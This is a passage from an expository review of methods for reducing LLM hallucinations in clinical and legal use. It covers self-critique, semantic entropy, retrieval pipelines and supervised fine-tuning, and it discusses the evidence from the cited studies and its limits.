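Showing a past error did not help any of the models. Examples of good answers, alone or combined with past errors, did little better. Self-critique produced corrected gains of 1.2 to 9.0 points, which were statistically significant for DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen2.5. Liao and colleagues did not test self-critique without the retrieved example, but since examples alone helped so little, the critique probably accounts for most of the gain.

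The size of the gains is uncertain. The correction formula is

true accuracy = (judged accuracy − 0.154) / (0.954 − 0.154)

Here 0.954 is the share of correct answers that GPT-4o accepted, and 0.154 is the share of wrong answers it accepted, based on only 13 wrong answers. The formula multiplies every difference by 1.25, so it cannot turn a fall into a rise. Yet BioMistral's judged accuracy fell by 3.0 points while its corrected accuracy rose by 2.3. The corrected figures are each model's best results, so they may come from different runs. DeepSeek's improvement is large on either measure, but the evidence for the other models is weaker.

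BioMistral's failure also matters for combining self-review with fine-tuning. According to Liao and colleagues, long discharge notes nearly filled its prompt, and its biomedical training left it unable to follow the instruction to criticise itself. It often produced unrelated medical facts instead.

### Semantic entropy

The second approach uses the randomness in a model's output. When a model has no firm basis for an answer, small random differences can lead it to different answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call the resulting arbitrary errors confabulations. When they asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes an incorrect one, KRAS G12D.

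Counting different wordings would exaggerate the disagreement, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing. The method therefore groups answers by meaning. Software samples ten answers to the question, and a language model checks whether each answer implies another and the reverse. If both hold, the two answers go into the same cluster. The semantic entropy is then

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of cluster c and the sum covers all clusters. The simplest version uses the share of answers in each cluster as p(c), so it works even when a company does not reveal its model's token probabilities.

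Suppose that seven of ten answers name KRAS G12C, two name KRAS G12D and one names EGFR. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Using natural logarithms,

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 ≈ 0.80

H would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten differed. A deployer chooses a threshold and has the system abstain when H exceeds it. Entropy measures only how spread out the answers are, so H would still be 0.80 if the seven matching answers were wrong.

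The method needs a temperature above 0, because at 0 all ten runs would normally give the same answer and the entropy would be 0. Farquhar and colleagues drew their ten samples at temperature 1 and scored accuracy on a separate answer generated at 0.1. A hospital can do the same and keep its displayed answers repeatable.

A long text needs an extra step because two versions may mention different facts. For biographies written by GPT-4, the team split each text into single claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled new answers to every question and measured the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This method resembles chain-of-verification but measures how much the answers vary instead of relying on any one of them. It detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

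### How well disagreement finds wrong medical answers

Researchers usually measure such detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of wrong answers the detector catches against the share of correct answers it wrongly flags, at every threshold for flagging an answer. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

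Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets. Entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.69, as did a classifier trained to predict errors from the model's internal state. The classifier did worse when the questions differed from its training data. The question sets covered trivia, maths and the life sciences, and the researchers left out supporting passages to make errors more common.

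Eryılmaz and colleagues measured disagreement on medical tasks by drawing ten direct answers to each question and calculating the entropy of the answers. They also measured how much accuracy would rise if the system answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about.

| Task | AUROC | Gain in accuracy on the answered half |
|---|---|---|
| LongHealth (long patient records) | 0.73 | 10.2 points |
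| BioASQ (biomedical research questions) | 0.69 | 10.3 points |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 0.58 | 4.9 points |
| MIMIC-IV-ED (where emergency patients go next) | 0.56 | 4.3 points |

All four gains were larger than those from abstaining at random. A majority vote over the same ten samples raised accuracy by only 0.15 points, so the disagreement was far more useful for flagging unreliable answers than for choosing better ones.

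Abstaining on half of all questions is a serious drawback, and many errors remain. If a model answered 70% of questions correctly overall, a gain of 10.2 percentage points would still leave about a fifth of the displayed answers wrong. For decisions about emergency patients, an AUROC of 0.56 means that a correct answer ranks above a wrong one only 56% of the time, little better than chance.

The difference between tasks depends on how consistently the models repeated their errors. On LongHealth, correct answers had an average self-agreement of 0.94 and wrong ones 0.77. For emergency patients the figures were closer, at 0.83 and 0.79, possibly because a model with a general bias, for example towards admitting patients, will make the same wrong choice each time.

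### Errors that a model repeats

If a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability q each time, ten independent samples will all contain it with probability q¹⁰. At q = 0.7 this is about 3%, but at q = 0.99 it is about 90%. When all ten samples give the same wrong answer, the entropy is 0, as it would be if all ten were correct. An outdated guideline can cause this kind of error, because a model that learned the guideline's old threshold from many documents may repeat it every time.

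Training can also make answers more uniform without making them more accurate. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) points out that models trained to follow instructions may vary their answers little even when they are uncertain. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) found that consistency and accuracy were independent on clinical questions, so a model could give the same wrong answer however a clinician phrased the question. The paper suggests that a small model trained to imitate a larger one may copy the larger model's errors.

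Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, counted unanimous wrong answers in a system that samples eight answers at a time from a small open model. All eight answers agreed in the first round on 746 US licensing exam questions, and 100 of these unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a harder, expert-level question set, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. No disagreement threshold could separate these errors from correct unanimous answers, because neither group shows any disagreement.

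Their remedy is to look for evidence against the unanimous answer. The model writes search queries that might support other options, software retrieves documents, and the model answers eight more times with those documents in the prompt. Across the tests, 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong unanimous answers changed, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of correct ones. Searching for opposing evidence therefore helps find some errors that repeated sampling misses, but most of the wrong answers did not change.

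The system also compares the reasons given for the eight answers, since a shared misconception may come with conflicting explanations. Using both signals, it answered 55% of the unanimous questions, with an error rate of 9.0%. Its statistical guarantee only caps the error rate at 15%, which is higher than the 13.4% error rate of the unanimous exam answers before any abstention.

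## Retrieving documents at question time

Retrieval, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), places relevant passages in the prompt. Unlike self-review and repeated sampling, it can supply a fact that the model never learned, such as a guideline issued after the developer collected the training text. If the passages are correct and current, the model only has to report the answer faithfully, not remember it.

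### How the pipeline works

Rewthamrongsris, Thongchotchat and colleagues (2025) built a typical pipeline in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis*. They wanted models to answer questions about the antibiotics that some dental patients take before treatment to prevent infective endocarditis, a life-threatening heart infection.

The team's corpus, the collection of documents to search, contained only the American Heart Association's 2021 guideline. Software converted the PDF to text, used the typography to find section headings, and split each section into passages of about 1,000 characters, for a total of 117. Neighbouring passages shared 200 characters, which helped preserve the context of sentences near a boundary.

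An embedding model then converted each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a search library stored the vectors in an index. The same embedding model converts each incoming question into a vector. The software compares the question's vector q with each passage's vector d by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q · d is the dot product of the vectors, and |q| and |d| are their lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. The highest-scoring passages go into the prompt with the question, and the model writes its answer. Many systems also number the passages and tell the model to cite one for each claim so that a reader can check it. The cited passage may still not support the claim.

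Similarity of meaning can be a poor guide when exact names matter, as they do with drugs. Many systems therefore combine it with a count of shared words:

score = α × semantic similarity + (1 − α) × keyword overlap

The deployer sets α between 0 and 1. Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient can take clarithromycin with apixaban, and keyword overlap is the share of those two drug names that a passage contains. Passage A is a terse table row about exactly this pair, with a semantic similarity of 0.70 and a keyword overlap of 1. Passage B is a fluent paragraph about a similar pair, erythromycin and warfarin, with a similarity of 0.80 and an overlap of 0. Semantic similarity alone would put passage B first. With α = 0.7, the scores are

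Passage A: 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.79

Passage B: 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.56

Passage A now ranks first, as it would for any α below about 0.91. But a keyword search alone for "Tylenol" would miss a passage that mentions only acetaminophen.

### Package inserts and prescription review

When a hospital's software already has a record of which drugs a question concerns, it can look them up directly. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at a Chinese teaching hospital. It used Qwen3-14B, an open model that ran on the hospital's own server, so patient data never left the hospital's network.

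The team divided drug package inserts into five fields: indications, dosage, contraindications, interactions, and precautions for groups such as children. Their database had 583 entries. For each prescription, the software matched the drug codes and copied the corresponding fields into the prompt. If a drug had no entry, the system flagged it for a pharmacist to review by hand. A similarity search, by contrast, returns its best matches even when none concerns the right drug, unless the deployer sets a minimum score.

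The model reviewed 213 randomly sampled outpatient prescriptions, once with the inserts and once without. Two senior pharmacists judged the problems it reported and counted any statement that contradicted the insert or established clinical guidance as a hallucination. The model hallucinated on 42 prescriptions (19.7%) without the inserts and on 10 (4.7%) with them. It had also hallucinated on nine of those 10 without the inserts.

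The inserts reduced some kinds of hallucination much more than others. Without them, the model gave wrong dosing advice in 19 cases, false indications in 7 and invented drug interactions in 16. With them, dosing and indication errors fell from a combined 26 to 2, while interaction errors fell only from 16 to 8.

Most of the remaining interaction errors occurred in prescriptions with more than two drugs. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model may extrapolate when information from several inserts overlaps. The model can copy a dose from one insert, but it has to combine several to judge an interaction. Inserts generally list known interactions but not every safe combination.

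None of the 213 prescriptions contained a clinically significant interaction, so the study cannot show whether the system would catch one. The pharmacists also judged only explicit warnings, so they would have missed hallucinations in the model's reasons for approving a prescription. They checked the model's statements partly against the same inserts it had in its prompt, so the result is stronger evidence about faithfulness to the inserts than about general factual accuracy.

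The crossover part of the study tested whether the system helped two junior pharmacists. For each prescription, one worked unaided while the other saw the system's alerts, which drew on the inserts. Unaided reviews caught 34 of the 62 inappropriate prescriptions, and assisted reviews caught 61. The average review time fell from 2.33 to 1.12 minutes, excluding the 15 to 30 seconds the model spent on each prescription beforehand. The pharmacists never worked with alerts from the plain model, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the inserts.

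The system also raised 15 false alarms, five of which the pharmacists accepted. Inappropriate prescriptions made up 29% of this sample. Liu and colleagues calculate that if the share were 5%, about two thirds of the alerts would be false alarms.

### Mixed results with the endocarditis guideline

Rewthamrongsris and colleagues found much less benefit from their pipeline. They asked ten models 28 true-or-false questions about the guideline, five times each. For three of the models, they compared accuracy with scores from their earlier study, which did not use retrieval. GPT-4o's accuracy stayed at 78.6%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. When the prompt included the sentence "You are an experienced dentist", Claude still did worse with retrieval, but the other two improved.

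None of these changes was statistically significant, not even Grok 3's rise from 74.3% to 90.0% with the dentist sentence. But the test may have been unable to detect a real difference. If the team compared the five runs in pairs, the smallest p-value their test could produce was 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of hallucination here, because the team scored refusals and expressions of uncertainty as wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 42.1% with retrieval, below the 50% expected from guessing, perhaps because it often declined to answer.

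Rewthamrongsris and colleagues suggest that large models had probably already learned the 2021 guideline, so the passages added little new information. The guideline also presents antibiotic regimens in tables, which may have made them harder to retrieve. Retrieval did seem to solve the problem of outdated advice, however. In the earlier study, GPT-4o had cited advice from the 2007 guideline, but with retrieval, all ten models identified the 2021 version as current.

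Results elsewhere also vary, although pooled reviews find a benefit on average. In *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a study in which retrieval removed all hallucinations from answers about the contrast agents used in radiology. In their own experiment, they retrieved similar past cases instead of reference documents. Seven models inferred where in the brain a seizure began, based on the patient's symptoms and three similar cases in the prompt, with the possible answers in varying order. Scores rose for six models, but a paired test of accuracy confirmed the gain for only one.

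Yuan and colleagues also found that near-duplicates can make this kind of retrieval look better than it is. A simple program that relied on the most similar past cases scored 55.7 out of 100. Its score fell to 49.0 when the researchers stopped cases from the same publication from appearing in both the search collection and the test. A hospital that tests retrieval on its own records could also get an inflated result if the collection contains other notes about the test patients.

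### Legal research tools and "hallucination-free" claims

Lawyers, like doctors, need answers based on current, authoritative sources, and legal publishers have made some of the boldest claims for retrieval. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations. An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested these claims in spring 2024 (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2025). They put 202 preregistered questions to three products that used retrieval and to GPT-4 without it. They counted a response as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim.

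All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI still hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on a third. Ask Practical Law AI also gave incomplete responses, such as refusals or answers without citations, to 62% of questions. More than 40% of its remaining responses contained a hallucination.

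The advertised claim about citations was true only in that the links led to real documents. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real case that another judge had decided. LexisNexis told Law360 that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate (*Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*). Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions, so the rate in everyday use may well be lower.

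LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the study did not cover the newer products both companies have since released, Protégé from LexisNexis and CoCounsel from Thomson Reuters. A newer test, Vals AI's *VLAIR*, used answers to 200 legal research questions collected in July 2025. Three specialist products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT with web search scored 80%. The specialist products cited better authorities overall, but ChatGPT did better on questions that required the latest information, because legal products often search only their own databases.

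These scores measure accuracy, not how often the products hallucinated. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, and the market leaders were absent, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) still relies on Magesh and colleagues for the error rates of commercial tools. It also describes court filings that a federal court reviewed in October 2026, whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

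### Not found, found but ignored, found but wrong

The legal products list the documents they retrieve, so Magesh and colleagues could identify likely causes of each hallucination. Most of these causes fit a simple classification that also works for clinical systems.

The right passage may be missing from the corpus, or the search may fail to find it. Asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the real issue was negligence. Rewthamrongsris and colleagues describe a similar problem in medicine, where questions about a case often use different wording from the documents that would answer them. When the passage isn't found, a model may answer from memory. In the Vals AI test, ChatGPT sometimes did this even after reporting that it could not find a judgment or law.

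A model can also receive the right passage and ignore or misread it. Ask Practical Law AI, a legal research tool, stated that courts judge abortion restrictions by the "undue burden" standard, which the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. All three articles it cited discussed that reversal. Magesh and colleagues suggest that when a general rule conflicts with an exception, a model may follow the general rule because that rule appeared more often in its training data.

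Finally, the model may accurately report a passage that is outdated or does not apply. Lexis+ AI gave the same abandoned standard, but its source was a real, still valid case that described the old rule. A hospital could get this kind of error by leaving the 2007 endocarditis guideline in its index. If the index also held the newer version, the prompt might contain conflicting advice, and the model would have to identify which passage was current. Removing old versions, or at least labelling every passage with its date, would reduce that risk.

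Magesh and colleagues counted how often each cause contributed to a hallucination. Their categories only roughly match this classification because they could not see exactly which text each model received. One hallucination can have several causes, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

| Cause of hallucination | Failure type | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | Not found | 47% | 20% | 34% |
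| Reasoning error | Found but ignored or misread | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Inapplicable authority | Found but wrong | 38% | 23% | 34% |

A better search engine would probably have helped Lexis+ AI most. Westlaw often retrieved relevant documents and then misreported them, so it needed a model that reported their contents more accurately, or a check on the finished answer. A hospital can decide what to fix in its own system by finding out whether the errors come from retrieving the wrong documents or from misreporting the right ones.

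### Withdrawn drugs and current information

With retrieval, a deployer can update what the system knows without retraining the model. In the prescription system, when a package insert changes, the deployer edits one database record. Osama, Amjad and colleagues went further and had their system search for current safety information each time the model recommended a drug.

Osama, Amjad and colleagues wrote 103 multiple-choice questions for *Trust but Verify* (2026). In each, the most plausible treatment was a drug that had been withdrawn, banned or given a severe official warning. One was rofecoxib, an arthritis drug that its manufacturer withdrew in 2004 because of cardiovascular risks. As with outdated guidelines, a model can learn the old recommendation from articles written before the withdrawal. General writing about drugs may add to the problem. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy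 and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) found that such writing mentions benefits about twice as often as safety limits, an imbalance absent from official US drug labels.

Their system searches after the model has drafted an answer:

1. The model recommends one of the options.
2. A second prompt has it extract the name of the drug and the condition.
3. Software searches the web for withdrawals, bans and safety alerts concerning that drug.
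4. The same model, now instructed to act as a safety auditor, reads the results and accepts or rejects the drug.
5. If it rejects the drug, the model tries again without it, up to three times. If it finds no safe option, it declines to recommend one.

Searching for the drug after the draft can find information that a search for the original question might miss. A search for arthritis treatments might return nothing about rofecoxib's withdrawal, whereas a search for rofecoxib's regulatory status would probably find it.

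Osama and colleagues tested five open models, which made unsafe recommendations on 90% to 99% of the questions without the system and on 36% to 41% with it. These figures appear to include some choices of other drugs, because the share of answers that named the intended drug was lower, at 77% to 97% without the system and 26% to 34% with it. Between 14% and 26% of the system's individual steps failed, which may explain some of the remaining errors.

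The live search probably explains much of the improvement, but the experiment does not isolate its effect. The baseline prompt required the model to finish by naming an option, whereas the full system could decline to answer. The team did not test a version that could decline but had no search, or one that had the search results but no auditor.

A system that rejected everything would also get a perfect score on these questions, as it would on the earlier tests with invented details. Adding questions with safe answers would show how often the auditor rejects drugs that doctors should still use. Some of the drugs in the test carried only a severe warning, and doctors may still have good reasons to prescribe them.

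Access to current information did not always prevent the error. In a few conversations, Osama and colleagues asked commercial models with web browsing about similar cases, and the models still recommended withdrawn drugs. GPT-5.3 mentioned that one drug had been withdrawn but recommended it anyway. These conversations are too few to show how often models find such information and fail to use it. The auditor step addresses this problem by having the model decide whether the drug is safe to recommend before the answer reaches the user.

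## Supervised fine-tuning and why it can add errors

Unlike the methods described so far, supervised fine-tuning changes the answering model's parameters. A hospital might use it to teach a model to follow the layout of the hospital's notes, or to leave a section blank when the transcript contains nothing relevant. Fine-tuning can remove most hallucinations on narrow tasks, but it can also add them if the example answers contain facts the model had not already learned or statements the source does not support.

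### How the training works

Each example pairs a prompt with the answer the model should give, such as a consultation transcript and the note a clinician approved for it. As in pretraining, software adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of each token, here the tokens of the approved answer. The quantity it tries to reduce is the cross-entropy loss, which the *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), on a medical model, describes as standard:

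loss = −(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | prompt, earlier answer tokens)

Here yₜ is the t-th token of the approved answer, which has T tokens. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so training focuses on tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

This loss does not measure whether the answer follows from the prompt. For example, if an approved note includes a dose that the doctor looked up elsewhere, training on that note makes the model more likely to write doses that are not in the transcript.

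Full fine-tuning changes every parameter. LoRA instead freezes each large parameter matrix W and trains an adapter made of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W + BA (with a scaling factor on BA). If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million parameters. At rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they hold about 131,000 trainable parameters, less than 1% as many as W. Training an adapter takes less memory than full fine-tuning, and the deployer can remove the adapter to get the base model back.

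An epoch is one pass through all the training examples. Training usually lasts several epochs, but after too many the model starts to memorise the examples. With early stopping, developers set some examples aside, test the model on them as training proceeds, and keep the version that does best.

### Facts the model does not know

An example answer can teach a model both how to answer and what to say. When the prompt contains a transcript, the model can take its facts from there and only has to learn how to use them. But an example that gives a drug's usual dose without a source relies on the model having already learned the dose. If it hasn't, training may teach it that dose, or may teach it to state doses it hasn't learned.

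Much of the later research on this problem builds on *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024). The study used Google's PaLM 2-S and short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. To test which facts the model could already supply, the researchers prompted it with each question using ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they collected the most probable answer and 16 random ones. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer.

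The team then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. They tested the trained models on other questions, using accuracy as a stand-in for hallucination. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, the unknown facts did almost no harm. By epoch 50 it had learned them all, and accuracy had fallen. The relationship was close to linear:

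accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned)

Both quantities are shares of the whole training set. If half the set consists of unknown facts, learning all of them should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. Measured accuracy fell by the same amount, from 43.0% at the best epoch to 38.8% at the end of training.

The damage was greatest when every fact in the training set was unknown. Accuracy fell to 55.8% on facts the model had consistently got right before training. Errors also increased on types of question that were not in the training set. For example, training on the locations of places could affect answers about who founded a company.

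Early stopping avoided most of this damage, as did removing the unknown facts. The team also replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of test questions, 61.8% of them correctly. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, while correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%. That could be a good trade-off in a clinical product, where a doctor can look up what the model leaves unanswered.

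### How new facts damage old ones

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) treats these errors as a form of forgetting. It counts a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning. Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and facts from Wikipedia. The training set contained 8,000 known facts, which taught the model the question-and-answer format, and 8,000 unknown facts. The researchers held out other known facts to measure forgetting.

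The model learned the format within one or two epochs and answered 93% of the held-out questions correctly. As it then learned the unknown facts, its held-out accuracy fell to 78%. When the team left the unknown facts out of training, held-out accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the drop came from the unknown facts, not from fine-tuning itself.

Accuracy fell more where the model's knowledge was less firmly established. On questions the model had originally answered correctly only some of the time, accuracy dropped from about 64% to 43%. Questions about rare side effects may well belong in this group.

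The team compared several ways to prevent the loss:

| What the team trained | New facts learned | Held-out questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| All parameters, with known facts only | None in training | 95.8% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| LoRA adapter, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| All parameters, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

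Attention layers move information between tokens, while feed-forward layers process each token separately and appear to store many of a model's facts. Training only the attention layers taught the model the format but almost none of the new facts. This would suit a hospital that wants to change how a model writes without changing the facts it stores. But the team reports in an appendix that training all the attention parameters still caused forgetting in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so they had to restrict training to one group of those parameters.

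Self-distillation lets the model learn new facts while limiting other changes. The team first trained it for one epoch on known facts, then saved a frozen copy, called the teacher. Training continued on all the facts with an added penalty:

total loss = cross-entropy loss + λ × distillation loss

distillation loss = τ² × average over tokens of Σ p log(p/q)

For each possible next token, p is the teacher's probability and q is the probability from the model in training. The sum is 0 when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. The temperature τ, set to 0.5, adjusts both sets, and λ, set to 1, controls the strength of the penalty. The penalty uses only training examples, but it also protected facts outside the training set. Held-out accuracy fell by about 2 points from its peak instead of 15.

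LoRA did not prevent the loss, even though it freezes the original parameters. Held-out accuracy was 83.4% with the larger adapter and 81.4% with a rank-16 one. Removing the adapter would restore the old answers but also remove the new facts.

The controlled experiment probably overstates the damage from ordinary training data, where new facts are less concentrated. The team also trained the model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. Held-out accuracy ended 7.4 points below the peak across all runs, but only 2.6 points below its starting value. With self-distillation, it ended 3.1 points above its starting value, and when a model graded the answers, those from self-distillation were rated better slightly more often than those from standard fine-tuning.

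### Interference between similar names

A model might forget facts because it runs out of room for them, or because it learns to answer every question whether or not it knows the answer. Kaplan and colleagues argue that a main cause is interference between names that the model represents similarly.

They tested this by teaching the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with a million realistic names, but never by more than 4 with any number of random identifiers. If storage were the problem, the identifiers should have done similar damage.

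The team then mixed the two kinds of name to create four levels of similarity to real cities. After 10,000 new facts, the loss rose with similarity, from 2.1 points to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3. A simplified mathematical model of memory predicts this order. In it, learning one new fact changes the score of a possible answer about an old name by

change in score = learning rate × effect on that answer × overlap between the two names

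Training a model on the fact that Bergadena is in Greece also makes it more likely to place Milan in Greece, because the two names have similar internal representations. Training on the random identifier produces an equally strong update, but the identifier's representation overlaps much less with Milan's.

This is good evidence for interference, though it does not rule out a learned habit of guessing. Random identifiers look nothing like real names, so a model could learn to guess only when it sees a random identifier. The mixed names might trigger the habit to different degrees.

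Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found a related change inside the model. As the model learned new facts about invented people, it gave less weight to the person's name in a question and more to the surrounding words. The errors spread mainly to questions with similar wording, where performance fell by 17% to 19%. Performance fell by 6% to 7% on differently worded questions, even when the meaning was the same.

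Their experiments also suggest some precautions. New facts did the most damage when all the training examples of one type, such as those about a person's university, were new. Even a small number of such examples could cause serious errors. Ending the training with known facts repaired much of the damage. When these made up 20% of the training data, accuracy was close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and higher than when the same examples were mixed in at random.

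Medicine has many similar names. Lisinopril, enalapril and ramipril share an ending because they belong to the same class, so training a model on a new drug in that class might disturb what it knows about the others. But neither team tested drug names. Their facts came from Wikipedia or invented biographies, and their main models were small, although the basic forgetting effect also appeared in larger ones.

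### Matching the examples to the model

A developer can avoid teaching a model facts it doesn't know by removing them from the example answers. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) did this for longer texts in *Stick to What You Know*. A larger model split each example answer into single claims and wrote five questions about each factual claim. The base model answered every question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions produced a matching answer and no more than two produced a contradictory one. The larger model then rewrote the example answer without the unknown claims.

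The team trained one version of Qwen 3 4B on the original examples and another on the rewritten ones, then asked each to write 500 biographies. Training on the rewritten examples raised the share of claims that Wikipedia supported from 36.0% to 56.2%. These percentages imply that unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, but supported claims also fell, from 5,061 to 2,561. Much of the change came from refusals, which rose from 4 to 252. On a broader set of 500 subjects, the model trained on the rewritten examples refused only 55 times, and unsupported claims fell by about half while supported ones fell by about a quarter.

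A model fine-tuned on correct reference texts can still make many unsupported claims. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested this with definitions of medical terms. When the team fine-tuned Mistral-7B on text from Wikipedia articles, the articles supported 56.8% of its claims about new terms. The figure was 68.8% when they fine-tuned it on its own definitions, after removing claims that a small classifier rated as false based on the model's internal state. The team kept both sets of training texts equally long, so the length of those texts does not explain the difference. The model scored 34.6% before fine-tuning, but its answers were much longer, averaging 66 claims, so this score is harder to compare.

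These results support using fine-tuning to change how a model answers and supplying new facts another way. Becker and colleagues consider retrieval or further pretraining better for adding knowledge, although medically trained models do not always outperform general ones. Liao and colleagues add that facts learned through fine-tuning go out of date, and that repeated retraining may cause more forgetting.

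### Why extraction suits fine-tuning

The strongest clinical result comes from a task in which the prompt contains every fact the model needs. *Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes* (Abumelha, AL-Malaise AL-Ghamdi and colleagues, 2025) used notes that medical students wrote during a US licensing exam. The model received a note and a list of features to look for, such as pain in the upper abdomen. For each feature, it had to copy the matching words from the note or report that there were none.

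The team trained Mistral Nemo in two phases. The first was ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The second added penalties for confident errors:

total loss = cross-entropy loss + 0.2 × hallucination penalty + 0.5 × omission penalty

The omission penalty had more weight because, after the first phase, the model missed features more often than it invented them. The comparison model was Mistral Nemo with no further training and four to six worked examples in its prompt. All versions used the same software to check that the extracted text appeared in the note.

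On 1,839 test notes with 20,360 annotated features, hallucinated features fell from 3,081 to 311, or by 89.9%. Missing features also fell, from 6,376 to 708, so the model did not reduce hallucinations simply by extracting less. Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 notes reduced hallucinated features to 465, or by 84.9%, so the special penalties and the other 600 notes accounted for only a small part of the improvement.

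The task suits fine-tuning for several reasons. The answer is in the prompt, so the examples do not require the model to learn new medical facts. "Not found" is a valid answer, so the model can learn when to leave a field blank. Annotators can check each extraction against the note, which makes reliable examples easier to produce.

Models also perform better when questions are clear and ask for one thing. *Synthetic data distillation enables the extraction of clinical information at scale* reports much better performance on questions such as a patient's highest creatinine value than on those requiring several steps, such as whether the patient qualifies for a trial. It also reports that when a note did not mention a disease, models sometimes concluded that the patient had never had it. Asking whether the note recorded the disease removed the ambiguity.

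The 89.9% figure may not apply to hospital records. The exam used only ten clinical cases, all of which appeared in both the training and test notes, so the model had already seen examples of what to look for. The annotations also contained mistakes, and some "hallucinated" features were actually in the notes. Other errors were real; for a feature about an asthma inhaler giving no relief, the model extracted a statement that Tylenol had not helped.

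### Training on reasoning steps

When a task requires medical knowledge and reasoning, the fine-tuning examples can include both as well as the final answer. *ClinHallu* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about medical images. Its full examples described the image, stated the relevant medical knowledge, and combined the two to reach an answer. Qwen3.5-Plus wrote these steps, and the team then fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on different parts of the examples. The table gives the results on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions.

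| Training examples | Correct answers | Hallucinations about the image | Hallucinations about medical knowledge | Hallucinations in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 32.3% | 6.2% | 3.3% |
| Answers only | 82.8% | 28.2% | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Medical knowledge step | 81.9% | 31.5% | 11.0% | 3.6% |
| All three steps | 83.7% | 22.6% | 4.2% | 2.7% |

Training on all three steps gave the best results here and on a set of pathology questions, where knowledge hallucinations fell from 14.2% to 7.8%. Training on answers alone raised accuracy but did less to correct the reasoning behind them. A model can learn to choose the right answer while still describing something that is not in the image.

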